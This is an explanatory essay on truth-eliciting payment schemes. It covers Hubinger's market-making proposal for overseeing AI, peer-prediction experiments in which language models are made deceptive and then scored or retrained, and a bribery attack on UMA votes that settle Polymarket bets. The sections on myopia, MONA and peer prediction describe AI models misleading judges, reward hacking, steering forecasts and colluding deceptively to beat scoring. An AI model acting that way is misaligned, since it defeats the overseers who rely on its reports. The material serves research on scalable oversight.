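*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) notes that both methods sometimes reward misleading arguments. Ben, for example, earned 0.30 for his load test while saving the rebuttal for later. Hubinger proposes letting Ben question a copy of himself saved when he made an earlier argument. If the copy reveals that the argument was a lie, the forecast should return to where it was before the lie, and Ben earns as much for exposing the lie as he did for telling it. Ada should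 then learn that lies get exposed, and stop moving her forecast when she sees one. This doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, whose flaws Ben can't find either.

A forecast can also stop moving before the judge has heard everything. One reader imagined a first argument so manipulative that it persuades the judge to read nothing else, which could also happen in a debate. Another asked about questions that take much longer to settle than any in Ada's training. For someone in 1690, the merits of liberal democracy would have been such a question. If every training run stopped after the same number of rounds, Ada would learn to predict an opinion that might still be changing. Hubinger would stop a run only when the forecasts settle, but didn't know how a trained model would handle a question that took longer than any it had seen.

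*Evidence Markets* (2026) combines the two roles that Hubinger separates. Traders in its market can report a belief, submit evidence or do both. Payments can depend on the submitted evidence instead of an outside event, so a trader might bet on a conclusion and submit only the evidence for it. The paper derives a limit on how much this selection can change the trader's belief about how the market will settle.

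### What the judge has to work out

A reader of Hubinger's post objected that market making demands more of the judge than debate does. A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, while a market-making judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments themselves, with no reason to trust whoever makes them. The reader therefore compared market making to NP, the problems whose solutions a judge can check, and debate to the larger class PSPACE.

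The reader's example was a list of numbers and a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. Two debaters can settle the total of 1,024 numbers in about ten rounds by halving the list each time, as in the prime-counting debate. But Ben has to show all 1,023 additions, because the judge can't check his claim about the total of half the list.

Hubinger replied that Ben could quote Ada's own forecasts, and changed the proposal to let him ask her other questions. Suppose the list is 3, 5, 2 and 6, and Ada predicts that the judge will settle on 17. Ben asks her for the totals of the first half and the second half, and she says 8 each time. He shows these answers to the judge, who adds them up and settles on 16, and Ben profits from the change. To prevent this, Ada has to say 16 from the start. For the same reason, her answers have to be right about each half, and about each smaller part, down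 to single numbers, which the judge can read. At the stable point, Ada gives the right total immediately, however long the list is.

In a follow-up post, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger extends this argument to every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. If the models can also refer to texts too long for the judge to read, the argument covers every problem that a computer can solve at all. The judge often can't verify the answers, so the proofs assume that the models are already optimal and that the judge knows this. A commenter pointed out that nobody can build a machine that plays optimally on large problems, so the proofs don't establish that the models people train will be safe. Another replied that it is still useful to know what a method would lead to if the models were optimal.

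The reader who raised the original objection had a similar worry about training. Early on, many of Ada's answers will be wrong, and a judge who trusts them will reward more wrong answers. Wrong answers could also support each other in a circle. Ben might defend "8 − 5 = 2" by quoting Ada's answer that 2 + 5 is 8, and defend that by quoting her answer that 8 − 5 is 2. The list of numbers avoids this because each claim rests on claims about shorter lists. Another commenter suggested that a judge could put more trust in Ada's answers to simpler questions, so that correct answers would spread from short lists to longer ones. But it is often unclear which of two questions in ordinary language is simpler. Hubinger replied that a judge could, at least in theory, accept only non-circular arguments. The reader doubted that a judge could do this in practice, but thought it plausible that some other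 argument would always break the circle. Hubinger and the reader both wanted to see experiments.

The reader also doubted that the forecast would always settle. Suppose 700 of 1,000 coins are heads, and Ben can show the judge only ten coins. The judge counts the heads they have seen and assumes half the other coins are heads, so their estimate is 500 before Ben starts. If Ada expects Ben to show ten heads, she forecasts 505. Ben can then show a tail first, which lowers her forecast to 504 and earns him a full point. If she expects tails, showing a head earns him just as much. The only stable arrangement is for Ben to be equally likely to show a head or a tail each time. Ada then starts at 500, and every coin moves her forecast by half a point. Her forecast never settles and stays about 200 below the correct count of 700.

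The judge could solve this problem too by relying on Ada's answers about smaller groups of coins. The reader accepted that such a strategy exists but doubted that a judge would find one for every question.

### Looking only one step ahead

Hubinger requires both models to be *myopic*, meaning each tries to maximize only its payoff from the current step. Paul Christiano had concluded that Grace's scheme fails without this condition, because an expert who plans ahead would split the evidence into tiny pieces to collect more payments.

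Under Hubinger's payment for yes-or-no questions, splitting an argument earns nothing extra, since three moves of 10 points earn the same as one move of 30. But Ben can gain by alternating between the two sides. Suppose he has two arguments that each double the odds that the bridge is safe and two that each halve them, and Ada takes every argument at face value. A myopic Ben presents both favourable arguments at once, moving the forecast from 50% to 80%, then both unfavourable ones, moving it back, and earns 0.60. If he instead alternates single arguments, the forecast rises to 67% and returns to 50% twice, and he earns 0.67.

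For open-ended questions, Ada forecasts a probability for every possible answer, and Ben's payment is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly her old forecast predicts her new one. This measure favours large jumps in her forecast, so in the same example Ben would earn 0.42 for the myopic strategy and 0.23 for alternating.

Ada also has to be myopic, because her forecast influences which argument Ben chooses, and so what the engineer ends up believing. Her best possible score is −0.673 if the engineer ends at 60%, but −0.056 if the engineer ends at 99%. She would gain by steering the engineer towards certainty, just as the newspaper's AI model gained by making a bank run more predictable. Hubinger wants her to predict as if her forecasts had no influence.

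The coin example led to a dispute about what myopia means. If Ben could show every coin, Ada could give the right count from the start and Ben would earn nothing. The reader argued that Ben would do better by sometimes withholding a coin at random, so that Ada couldn't learn what to expect. Hubinger replied that a myopic Ben ignores how his habits affect what Ada learns. This answers the objection when Ben can show all the coins, but it doesn't help when he can show only ten, because switching from a head to a tail earns him more immediately, even if nothing about Ada changes.

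Hubinger thinks the main advantage of market making is that it works with models that look only one step ahead. Debaters have to plan for a whole debate, so to be sure that a debater isn't behaving well now to gain an advantage in later debates, an overseer has to find out how far ahead it plans. With Ada and Ben, the overseer only has to detect whether they plan beyond the current step, which Hubinger thinks is considerably easier. Training on immediate rewards removes one incentive to plan ahead but doesn't guarantee that a model won't. Hubinger therefore proposes that the judge, with Ada's help, estimate the chance that each model is planning ahead and penalize it accordingly. It was unknown whether this would work.

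*MONA* (2025) develops a related training method to reduce reward hacking, which is when a model earns reward by exploiting errors in the overseer's judgment. The method trains a model on its immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how useful each action will be later, so the model has no incentive to pursue a long plan that the overseer doesn't understand. The model can still exploit the overseer's mistake about a single action, and Ben's misleading use of the load test needs only a single action.

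### A test with language models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version on 16 language models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. Each test used two copies of the same model. The first, the market maker, gave an answer, its reasoning and a probability. The second, the trader, wrote one sentence intended to move that probability as far as possible. This continued until the market maker had given ten answers or its last three probabilities were within 20 percentage points of one another. Gho and colleagues then compared the accuracy of the market maker's first and final answers.

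The questions covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday moral dilemmas (Scruples), general knowledge and reasoning (CommonsenseQA 2.0), and two parts of a test of moral judgment (ETHICS). The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Models | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
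| Qwen (7) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +10.0 |
| Llama (4) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Individual results varied widely. One Qwen model gained 20 points on the justice questions, but accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test. Medium-sized models tended to gain the most. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate sometimes improved more on the first answer.

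The experiment provides little evidence about the equilibrium. Gho and colleagues prompted the models but did not train them, so neither model earned anything for a good forecast or a persuasive argument. There was no separate judge, and the market maker gave its own opinion instead of predicting someone else's. The prompt also forbade the trader from making anything up, which is the behaviour the payments are supposed to discourage. Under the stopping rule, a probability could go from 60% to 80% and back and still count as settled. Because the baseline was the model's first answer, some of the improvement may have come from answering the question several times, regardless of what the trader wrote.

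One could test this directly by training both models on their payoffs and checking whether the forecasts converge to the truth. The reader who came up with the coin example considered programming it to run this test, and guessed that Ada would not learn to report the right number.

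## Paying reporters by comparison with other reports

Suppose the bridge owner wants to know whether people find the bridge pleasant to cross, a question that neither an event nor a judge can settle. Ada and Ben each cross it and form an opinion, "good" or "bad".

The simplest way to pay them is *output agreement*, the rule the owner used when they looked for cracks: both earn a reward if their answers match. Suppose that when one of them finds the bridge good, the other does too with probability 0.7, and when one finds it bad, the other does too with probability 0.6. (These figures imply that 4/7 of opinions are "good".) If Ben is honest, Ada should be honest as well. After a good crossing, "good" matches his answer 70% of the time and "bad" only 30%. After a bad one, "bad" matches 60% of the time and "good" 40%. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, in which their answers match with probability

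4/7 × 0.7 + 3/7 × 0.6 = 0.66.

But if both always say "good", they match every time. That is an equilibrium too, and it pays half as much again.

Honesty stops being an equilibrium if a peer probably won't share the reporter's opinion, as with the cracks at the two ends of the bridge. If Ada's bad crossing raises the chance that Ben's was also bad from 10% to only 30%, she should say "good" whatever she thinks. Lehmann's example is someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture but labels it "lynx", because that is what a partner will probably write.

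The ESP Game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish described in 2004, is a real use of this scheme. Two strangers see the same image and score when they type the same label. Waggoner and Chen's *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* treats the game's great practical success as a paradox, because the theory of such payments needs assumptions that the game seems to do without. The game may succeed partly because it pairs players at random and bans some words, which leaves them little to coordinate on except the image.

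### Treating an answer as a forecast

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the original *peer prediction* method in 2005. The owner treats Ada's answer as a forecast of Ben's and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. If *a* is Ada's answer and *b* is Ben's, the logarithmic version pays her

ln P(*b* | *a*),

where P(*b* | *a*) is the probability that Ben's opinion is *b* when Ada's is *a*. The owner can add a fixed fee to make the payments positive.

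| Ada's answer | If Ben says "good" | If Ben says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | ln 0.7 = −0.36 | ln 0.3 = −1.20 |
| "Bad" | ln 0.4 = −0.92 | ln 0.6 = −0.51 |

After a good crossing, Ada expects −0.61 from an honest answer and −0.79 from a lie. After a bad one, the figures are −0.67 and −0.87. The method also works for rare opinions, because it treats Ada's answer of "bad" as a forecast of how likely Ben is to say "bad", rather than as a bet that he will. In the example where a bad crossing raises that chance from 10% to 30%, the forecast is 30%, which is what Ada believes.

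The owner has to know these probabilities in advance, and both surveyors have to believe the same ones. Uninformative equilibria also remain a problem. Honest surveyors average −0.64 each, but they would get −0.36 if both always said "good" and −0.51 if both always said "bad". Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that the method makes honesty a strict equilibrium with any strictly proper scoring rule, but usually not the best paid one.

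### Answers that are more common than predicted

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) removes the need to know the probabilities by asking each person two questions: what is your answer, and what share of people will give each answer? Let *f*ₖ be the share who give answer *k*, let *g*ₖ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and let *y*ₖ be Ada's own prediction. If she answers *a*, her score is

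ln(*f*ₐ/*g*ₐ) + α Σₖ *f*ₖ ln(*y*ₖ/*f*ₖ).

The first term rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second term, weighted by α, is highest when her prediction is exactly right.

Suppose the owner asks a large crowd, and half of them say "bad". Those who said "bad" predicted that 60% would say so, and the other half predicted 30%. The geometric mean of these predictions is 42%, so "bad" was more common than predicted and earns ln(0.50/0.42) = 0.16, while "good" earns −0.06. Ada can't know beforehand which answer will earn more. But if she found the bridge bad, she expects 60% of people to agree with her, and she knows that those who found it good will predict only 30%. She therefore expects "bad" to be more common than predicted.

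The crowd must be large and share the same starting beliefs. Later versions work with as few as two or three people, but shared starting beliefs are harder to ensure. Lehmann cites published datasets in which respondents' starting beliefs often differed widely.

This method, too, has equilibria other than honesty. If everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone will, all scores are zero. The average score across the crowd is always (1 − α) times the average of the first term, so honesty gives a higher average score than everyone saying "good" if α is below 1. If α is 1, the scores add up to zero, so every equilibrium has the same average score. If everyone swaps the words "good" and "bad", the scores are the same as under honesty, whatever α is.

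### Subtracting agreement by chance

If Ada and Ben answer the same question about several bridges, the owner can check whether they agree more often about the same bridge than about different ones. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed this in 2013 for questions with two possible answers. Ada receives

[1 if she and Ben agree about bridge 1] − [1 if her answer about bridge 2 matches his about bridge 3].

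Honest answers about different bridges match with probability (4/7)² + (3/7)² = 0.51, so honest reporters net 0.66 − 0.51 = 0.15 on average. If both reporters always say "good", their answers match on the same bridge and across different bridges, so they net 1 − 1 = 0.

The owner doesn't have to know any probabilities, only that the bridges are comparable and that when one surveyor thinks well of a bridge, the other is more likely to as well. If there are more than two possible answers, she can use a rule called *correlated agreement*, which also counts two different answers, such as "good" and "excellent", as a match if they occur together more often than they would by chance. She needs to know which pairs these are, or estimate them from the answers.

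The *square root agreement rule* gets a similar result by dividing the reward for matching on an answer by the square root of how often two people both give that answer. In the example, two honest people both say "good" 40% of the time and both say "bad" 26% of the time, so honesty earns √0.40 + √0.26 = 1.14 on average, compared with 1 for always saying "good".

| Rule | Pay for honesty | Pay for always "good" | What the owner must know | Where honesty ranks |
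|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.66 | 1 | That a peer is likelier than not to share each opinion | Not the best paid |
| Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser | −0.64 | −0.36 | The probabilities | Usually not the best paid |
| Bayesian truth serum | Above 0 if α < 1 | 0 | That a large crowd shares its starting beliefs | Tied for best paid if α < 1 |
| Subtracting chance agreement | 0.15 | 0 | That the questions are comparable | Tied for best paid |
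| Square root agreement | 1.14 | 1 | That the questions are comparable | Tied for best paid |

All of these rules have equilibria other than honesty. Some pay the same as honesty because, as Lehmann notes, even rules designed to prevent collusion can't distinguish honest answers from everyone reporting the opposite. That equilibrium is unlikely to cause problems in practice.

A more worrying one uses another feature both surveyors can see. Suppose half the bridges are green, and Ada and Ben say "good" about the green ones and "bad" about the rest, without crossing any. They then agree about the same bridge every time and about different bridges half the time, so each nets 0.5, over three times what they would earn by reporting honestly. The proofs that honesty pays best assume that the surveyors have nothing in common to report except their opinions of the crossing.

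### A market without an outcome

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have reporters speak one after another, so that the scheme both collects what they know and combines it into one forecast. Traders replace each other's forecasts as they would under a market scoring rule, but each trades only once and no event settles the bets. After every trade, the market closes with a fixed probability. The final forecast *r* then takes the place of the outcome, and a trader who moved the forecast from *p* to *q* receives

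*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The last *k* traders get a flat fee instead. Nobody knows in advance whether they will be among them.

This payment is highest when *q* equals *r*, so each trader should report what she expects the final forecast to be. If she is honest and later traders believe her, that expectation is her own belief. But her report can also move *r*. Suppose the market opens at 50%, and Ada's evidence could lead her to believe either 49% or 99%, but in fact leads her to 49%. Only one trader follows her, and that trader knows almost nothing. If Ada is honest, the final forecast is about 49% and she earns almost nothing. If she reports 99%, the next trader believes her and reports about 99% too, and she earns 0.64. Like the forecaster in Hubinger's scheme, she gains by making the person whose forecast determines her payment more certain.

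The remedy is to put enough informed traders between Ada and the end of the market. Each adds evidence that she hasn't seen, so her lie has less and less effect on the final forecast, and a report that differs from the final forecast costs her money. The theorem says that honesty is a strict equilibrium if

*k* > ln[(ln *R*)(*R* − 1/*R*) ÷ 8(τη(1 − η))²] ÷ [−ln(1 − δ)], where *R* = (1 − η)/η.

Here η is the lowest probability that any piece of evidence can have under either answer to the question. τ is the smallest difference in strength between two pieces of evidence a trader might see, measured as the difference between their log likelihood ratios. δ measures how informative the least informed trader is, and is zero if that trader's evidence is worthless. If everyone's evidence points the right way 70% of the time, then η is 0.3, τ is 1.69 and δ is 0.083. The right-hand side is then 5.3,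 so six later traders are enough. With a closing probability of 1 in 26, the market would average 26 traders, and each would have a 79% chance of being paid by score.

Six seems too few when the forecast is already extreme. At 99%, a trader whose evidence favours "yes" would expect to earn 0.0021 by reporting honestly and 0.0024 by pretending the evidence favoured "no". Srinivasan and colleagues accept that, for a looser version of the condition, the number needed can rise steeply near 0% or 100%, but they see little need for more forecasts there.

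The theorem also assumes that the traders start with the same beliefs, that everyone's evidence is conditionally independent, and that everyone knows this. Conditional independence also makes immediate honesty an equilibrium in ordinary prediction markets. Unlike the result for those markets, the theorem requires every trader to be informed, and a stream of people with nothing to contribute would violate that requirement.

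Honesty is again one of several equilibria. Traders could all repeat the same number, though everyone after the first would earn zero from the score. In a variant that scores each trader against the trader a fixed even number of places later, traders could alternate between 0% and 100%, and each would earn an infinite amount. Scoring everyone against the same final forecast prevents this.

Lehmann's main criticism is that a contract that pays only its own closing price is a bubble with no fundamental value. He is criticizing a simpler design by Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, but the point applies here too. If all the traders expect the market to close at 80%, each does best by reporting 80%, whatever the facts are. The condition on *k* stops a trader from profiting by lying when later traders are honest, but it doesn't make those later traders honest.

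Two experiments have compared self-resolving markets with ordinary ones, both using simpler payment rules than Srinivasan and colleagues'. In Ahlstrom-Vij's 2020 experiment, participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and the market that settled on its own closing price was as accurate as the ordinary one. But very few participants passed the comprehension check, so many may not have realised their market was unusual. In the other experiment, from 2012, 78 people traded in an ordinary market or one of three self-resolving ones. The self-resolving markets did slightly worse, and on yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance.

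### Which equilibrium people choose

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled test of whether people paid by peer prediction settle on the honest equilibrium. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and told them a story about a group of children visiting a house on Halloween. The house is equally likely to be one of two types. Both types give out M&Ms and gummy bears, but M&Ms make up 20% of the sweets at one type and 70% at the other. Each child secretly gets one sweet. A clown then asks every child which kind they got, and pays each child an amount that depends on all the answers.

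Three or four players repeated the game for 20 or 30 rounds without talking to each other, and saw a summary of earlier answers. Their bonus was their average payment per round. In the first version, a player earned $1.50 for matching a randomly chosen peer's answer on M&Ms, $1.20 for matching on gummy bears, and $0.30 or $0.10 for a mismatch. The second version paid $1.50 for either match. Gao and colleagues designed the third and fourth versions, which had four players, to remove the attraction of identical answers. In the third, a player could always gain by breaking away from a unanimous group. In the fourth, unanimous answers earned only $0.15. In a fifth version, people played alone and earned $0.90 a round whatever they answered.

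| Version | Expected pay for honesty | Pay if all answer alike | Games that settled on one answer for all | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. M&Ms pay most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% on M&Ms | 5% at most |
| 2. Both pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| 3. Unanimity unstable | $0.90 | $0.80 or $0.90 | – | None |
| 4. Unanimity pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 or $0.10 | Under 2% | None |

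In the last two rows, the first payment is what each player earns when all players answer the same way, and the second is what one player would earn by answering differently.

In the first version, a third of the players said "M&Ms" from start to finish, and another third switched to it during the game. In the second, 32% of players began honestly, twice as many as in the first. But gummy bears were slightly more common than M&Ms, and in the exit survey players said that once they noticed this, they deliberately coordinated on answering "gummy bears". The third and fourth versions stopped players from all giving the same answer but didn't make them honest. More than half the players in the third answered almost at random, and only 16 to 20% in either version were honest throughout, compared with two thirds of players on flat pay.

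Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when reporting honestly takes no more effort than reporting strategically. Lehmann adds that the experiment's design made it easy to be strategic, since players had many rounds in which to coordinate, and that honesty took little effort because they only had to repeat what they had been told. Unlike the other groups, the flat-pay group had no other players to watch, so the payment rule may not explain the whole gap.

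### Tests that came out better

The main argument for these payments is that they encourage effort, which Aurélien Baillon, Cem Peker and Sophie van der Zee tested in an experiment. Participants had to say which of two boxes was the right one, and could draw marbles from the right box as evidence if they first did some unpaid work. One group earned a flat fee, one bet on the truth, and one bet on other people's answers. The experimenters explained the bets fully and never said that honesty was best. People who bet on others' answers did more work than those on a flat fee and less than those who bet on the truth, and the extra work made answers more accurate. In a closely related scheme, however, payment made no difference to honesty.

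Ezra Karger and colleagues paid 1,284 people for forecasts in one of three ways: a flat fee, a proper scoring rule, or closeness to the forecasts of a separate group of proven forecasters. Forecasts under the third method, *reciprocal scoring*, were clearly more accurate than those under the flat fee and not significantly less accurate than those under the proper scoring rule. But the participants had good reason to think the proven forecasters would be close to the truth, and the proven forecasters were paid for being right about events. Two ordinary groups predicting each other would have no such link to actual events.

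Variants of peer prediction have also slightly improved grading by students in a real class and self-reports by online workers. *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) found that peer prediction could perform about as well as prediction markets on a public opinion platform, while covering a much broader range of questions.

In most experiments on the Bayesian truth serum, the experimenters tell participants that honesty will earn them the most but don't explain the formula. Lehmann calls this the *intimidation method*, and it often works. In one study, people who really had to donate gave 44% of their earnings. People asked a hypothetical question said they would give 77%, but those who were also told that honesty paid said 47%. In another study, on voting to fund a public good, the same assurance closed less than half of the gap between hypothetical and real votes. These results show that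 people respond to the assurance, but they don't test the formula, because the assurance would be equally effective without one. The assurance may also be false, since honesty pays best only if other people are honest and the formula's assumptions hold.

An experiment by Ray Weaver and Prelec avoids this problem. Participants said which names and terms they recognised from a list that included made-up ones. They saw their scores after each answer but were not told that honest answers earned more. As the survey went on, they claimed to recognise fewer of the made-up items. So people can learn from feedback to be more honest, just as participants in Gao and colleagues' game learned from it to coordinate.

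### Scoring language models against one another

In January 2026, peer prediction got a substantial test on AI models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use it to score and train language models on questions that no available judge can be trusted to mark. One model, the *source*, answers a question. A second model, the *expert*, estimates the probability of the answer that a third model, the *target*, gave, first without seeing the source's answer and then with it. The source's score is

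ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

The models take turns as source and target, and the final score is the sum of the scores from all the pairings. If Ada were the source and Ben the target, and the expert knew the probabilities for the bridge, Ada would score 0.045 on average by reporting honestly. She would score zero by always saying "good", because the expert would learn nothing from her report.

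The method comes from an earlier proposal by Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu. If all the models share their starting beliefs, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues add a theorem for models whose beliefs differ. It shows that honesty is approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts drawn from the same population. Even with four possible answers and fairly mild disagreement, the formula can require about 700 participants and 700 experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so its results have to be judged without the theorem's guarantee.

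In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made a model dishonest by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects, and the training did not use the correct answers. The expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model being trained. The peer-prediction training recovered most of the accuracy lost in the deceptive training, and worked better than having a model of either 135 million or 7 billion parameters grade the answers directly.

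In tests of scoring alone, larger models tended to score higher across a range of 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Weak experts, however, often exposed deception better than strong ones. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times larger than a model grading them directly, the grades distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones less accurately than random guesses would. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert depends on the source, while an expert who can solve the problem alone learns little from it. A misleading answer therefore does more damage to the weak expert's prediction and to the source's score.

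The pattern is less regular than this explanation implies. When Qiu and colleagues compared an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing of expert and participants. The 81% came from an expert several times larger than the models it was scoring. The 44%, which is worse than chance, came from a 3-billion-parameter expert scoring 7-billion-parameter participants. Scores also correlated only weakly with whether a particular answer was correct, at best 0.19. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the correlation was −0.16, compared with 0.24 for a direct judge of the same size.

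Averaged by subject, the scores had a correlation with accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method did best in subjects where answers are often easiest to check, although it is meant for questions whose answers can't be checked.

Another worry, suggested by Ada and Ben's green bridges, is that honest models might score well just because they resemble each other. Qiu and colleagues repeated the scoring tests with participants from different model families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and with a model that ordinary training on human feedback had taught to mislead people. The advantage of weak experts remained.

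Deception by several models at once is harder to handle. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest models generally still scored higher, though the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. A single model also generally gained by switching to honesty with this smaller expert, whatever the others did, but the theorems don't cover models that change their answers together.

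Qiu and colleagues also trained the models on scores for a fixed collection of answers rather than in a real game, so the models could not adjust to each other's new answers or search over repeated rounds for whatever the expert rewards. Gao and colleagues' players needed several rounds to find the answer that paid best.

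## Token votes that settle prediction markets

When Polymarket's traders dispute how a bet came out, the platform usually leaves the decision to a vote by people who hold the token of UMA, a blockchain protocol. Voters gain by siding with the majority and lose by voting against it, much as Ada and Ben did when the owner paid them for matching answers. They can look up the facts, but nobody checks their verdict against the facts afterwards. Traders have bet hundreds of millions of dollars on some of these questions, so the votes test payment for agreement with far more money at stake than any experiment could.

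### From a proposal to a vote

Most markets settle without a vote. According to Polymarket, someone first proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to post an equal bond, and if nobody does, the proposal stands. A first challenge leads to a second proposal, and the question goes to UMA's token holders only if someone challenges that one too. The token holders then have one or two days to discuss the evidence and about two more to vote.

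According to Polymarket's *Resolution*, the winner of a challenge gets their own bond back and half of the loser's. A challenger therefore gains $375 by winning and loses $750 by losing, so someone who cares only about the bonds should challenge only if they are more than two-thirds sure of winning. Kleros, another blockchain arbitration service, is developing Stake Curate, which keeps the deposit at risk for longer. People lock up a deposit when they claim something is true, and a challenger can win it even if the claim becomes false only later (Kleros 2026).

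UMA's *DVM 2.0* gives the rules for the vote. Token holders must first stake their tokens, or lock them in the system. They then submit sealed votes and reveal them later. Anyone who votes for a losing answer, or doesn't vote, loses 0.1% of their stake, and those who voted for the winning answer share the proceeds. To win, an answer needs the support of 65% of all staked tokens, and at least 5 million tokens must take part. Otherwise UMA repeats the vote. Stakers also earn new tokens at a steady rate, however they vote.

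Suppose Ada has staked 10,000 UMA, worth about $5,100 at the price of $0.51 that Barron's (2026) reported in May. The total stake is 20 million tokens, and 90% of it backs the winning answer. Ada gains 1.1 UMA, or about 57 cents, if she votes with the majority, and loses 10 UMA, or $5.10, if she votes with the minority.

### A promise that costs nothing

UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* bases its case for honesty on a *Schelling point*, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. If voters can't collude, each is most likely to expect the others to vote for the truth. UMA seals the votes so that nobody can copy the early ones. Honesty is then an equilibrium, but so is everyone voting for the same false answer, as in any scheme that pays people to agree.

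An outsider can also remove the honest equilibrium by promising to pay everyone who votes for a false answer, but only if that answer loses. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes this attack and credits the idea to Andrew Miller. The table shows Ada's gain or loss in UMA if the outsider promises her 16 UMA, again with 90% of the stake on the winning side.

| Ada's vote | If the true answer wins | If the false answer wins |
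|---|---|---|
| True | +1.1 | −10 |
| False, without the promise | −10 | +1.1 |
| False, with the promise | +6 | +1.1 |

Ada should vote for whichever answer she expects to win if there is no promise, but the promise makes voting for the false answer better for her whichever answer wins. The other voters have the same incentives, so they also vote for the false answer. It therefore wins, and the outsider owes the voters nothing.

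The outsider needs enough money to make the promise believable, but not much. The true answer can't win without 65% of the stake, so the outsider would have to compensate at most 7 million losing tokens. At Ada's rate, that would cost 11,200 UMA, or about $5,700. A program on the blockchain could hold the money and pay it out automatically. Sealed votes don't prevent the scheme, because voters eventually reveal them.

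The table leaves out the case in which Ada's own vote decides the result. If the true answer has just under 65% of the vote without her, voting for it earns her a reward, while voting for the false answer only causes the vote to be repeated. This possibility matters to someone who holds several million tokens, but a holder of 10,000 can ignore it.

Buterin's preferred remedy is to require large deposits from voters and to take more from the losing side the closer the vote is. The outsider then has to promise more than the deposit. UMA's 0.1% penalty is far smaller than such a deposit. Buterin also considers having voters split almost evenly, so that the truth wins narrowly and nearly half of them collect the bribe. But each voter on the honest side would then be tempted to switch, and if enough did, the false answer would win.

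However, *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* points out that the scheme could ruin the outsider if it fails, because the outsider then has to pay everyone who went along with it. It might fail because some people will vote honestly whatever anyone offers, or never hear of the offer, and someone who wants the true answer to win can make a rival promise. But because UMA's penalties are small, even a failed attack would cost little compared with what traders have bet on the largest markets.

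### The price of the token

UMA's other defence is that voters own the token, which would lose its value if people stopped trusting the votes. Its chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that in a broken or manipulated system "the UMA token becomes worthless", so voters have a strong incentive to follow the rules. UMA uses the term *cost of corruption* for the value that attackers would destroy. It admits in its FAQ that attackers could probably still sell their tokens for something after a successful attack. UMA therefore makes stakers wait seven days to withdraw, which gives the price time to fall before they can sell.

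This argument is weak for small holders. Ada has 0.05% of the stake, so if the token collapses, she loses her $5,100 whichever way she voted. The argument is stronger for large holders, because their votes can decide the result. But Barron's put the value of all UMA tokens at only about $46 million, with the token's price 98% below its peak. At that price, 65% of a 20-million-token stake would be worth $6.6 million, although buying that many tokens would drive the price up. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, warns of a spiral in which each successful attack lowers the token's price and makes the next attack cheaper.

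A few holders have most of the votes. *SoK* found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of them and the largest 13 more than 65%, enough to pass any answer. This makes the outsider's promise less useful, since these holders can't ignore their effect on the result. They also don't need an outsider to change the result. Someone who has staked 1.3 million tokens risks about $660 by voting with the minority, so even a modest bet on the market could matter more to them than the penalty.

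A *Wall Street Journal* investigation from May 2026 linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to live Polymarket accounts (summarised in The Defiant, 2026). In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the contract. In most disputed markets, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes. These findings establish a conflict of interest but don't show how often it changed a result.

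### A deal that nobody had signed

In March 2025, traders on Polymarket were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's minerals deal before April, and had traded about $7 million. The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution* (2025) reports that the price of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, and that the market then settled as "yes" even though Ukraine had not officially agreed to a deal.

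Users blamed a "whale", a holder of a very large number of tokens. ForkLog cites a report that one holder cast 5 million tokens, 25% of the total, through three accounts. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* names an account with about 1.3 million tokens and says nobody seems to have made much money from the result.

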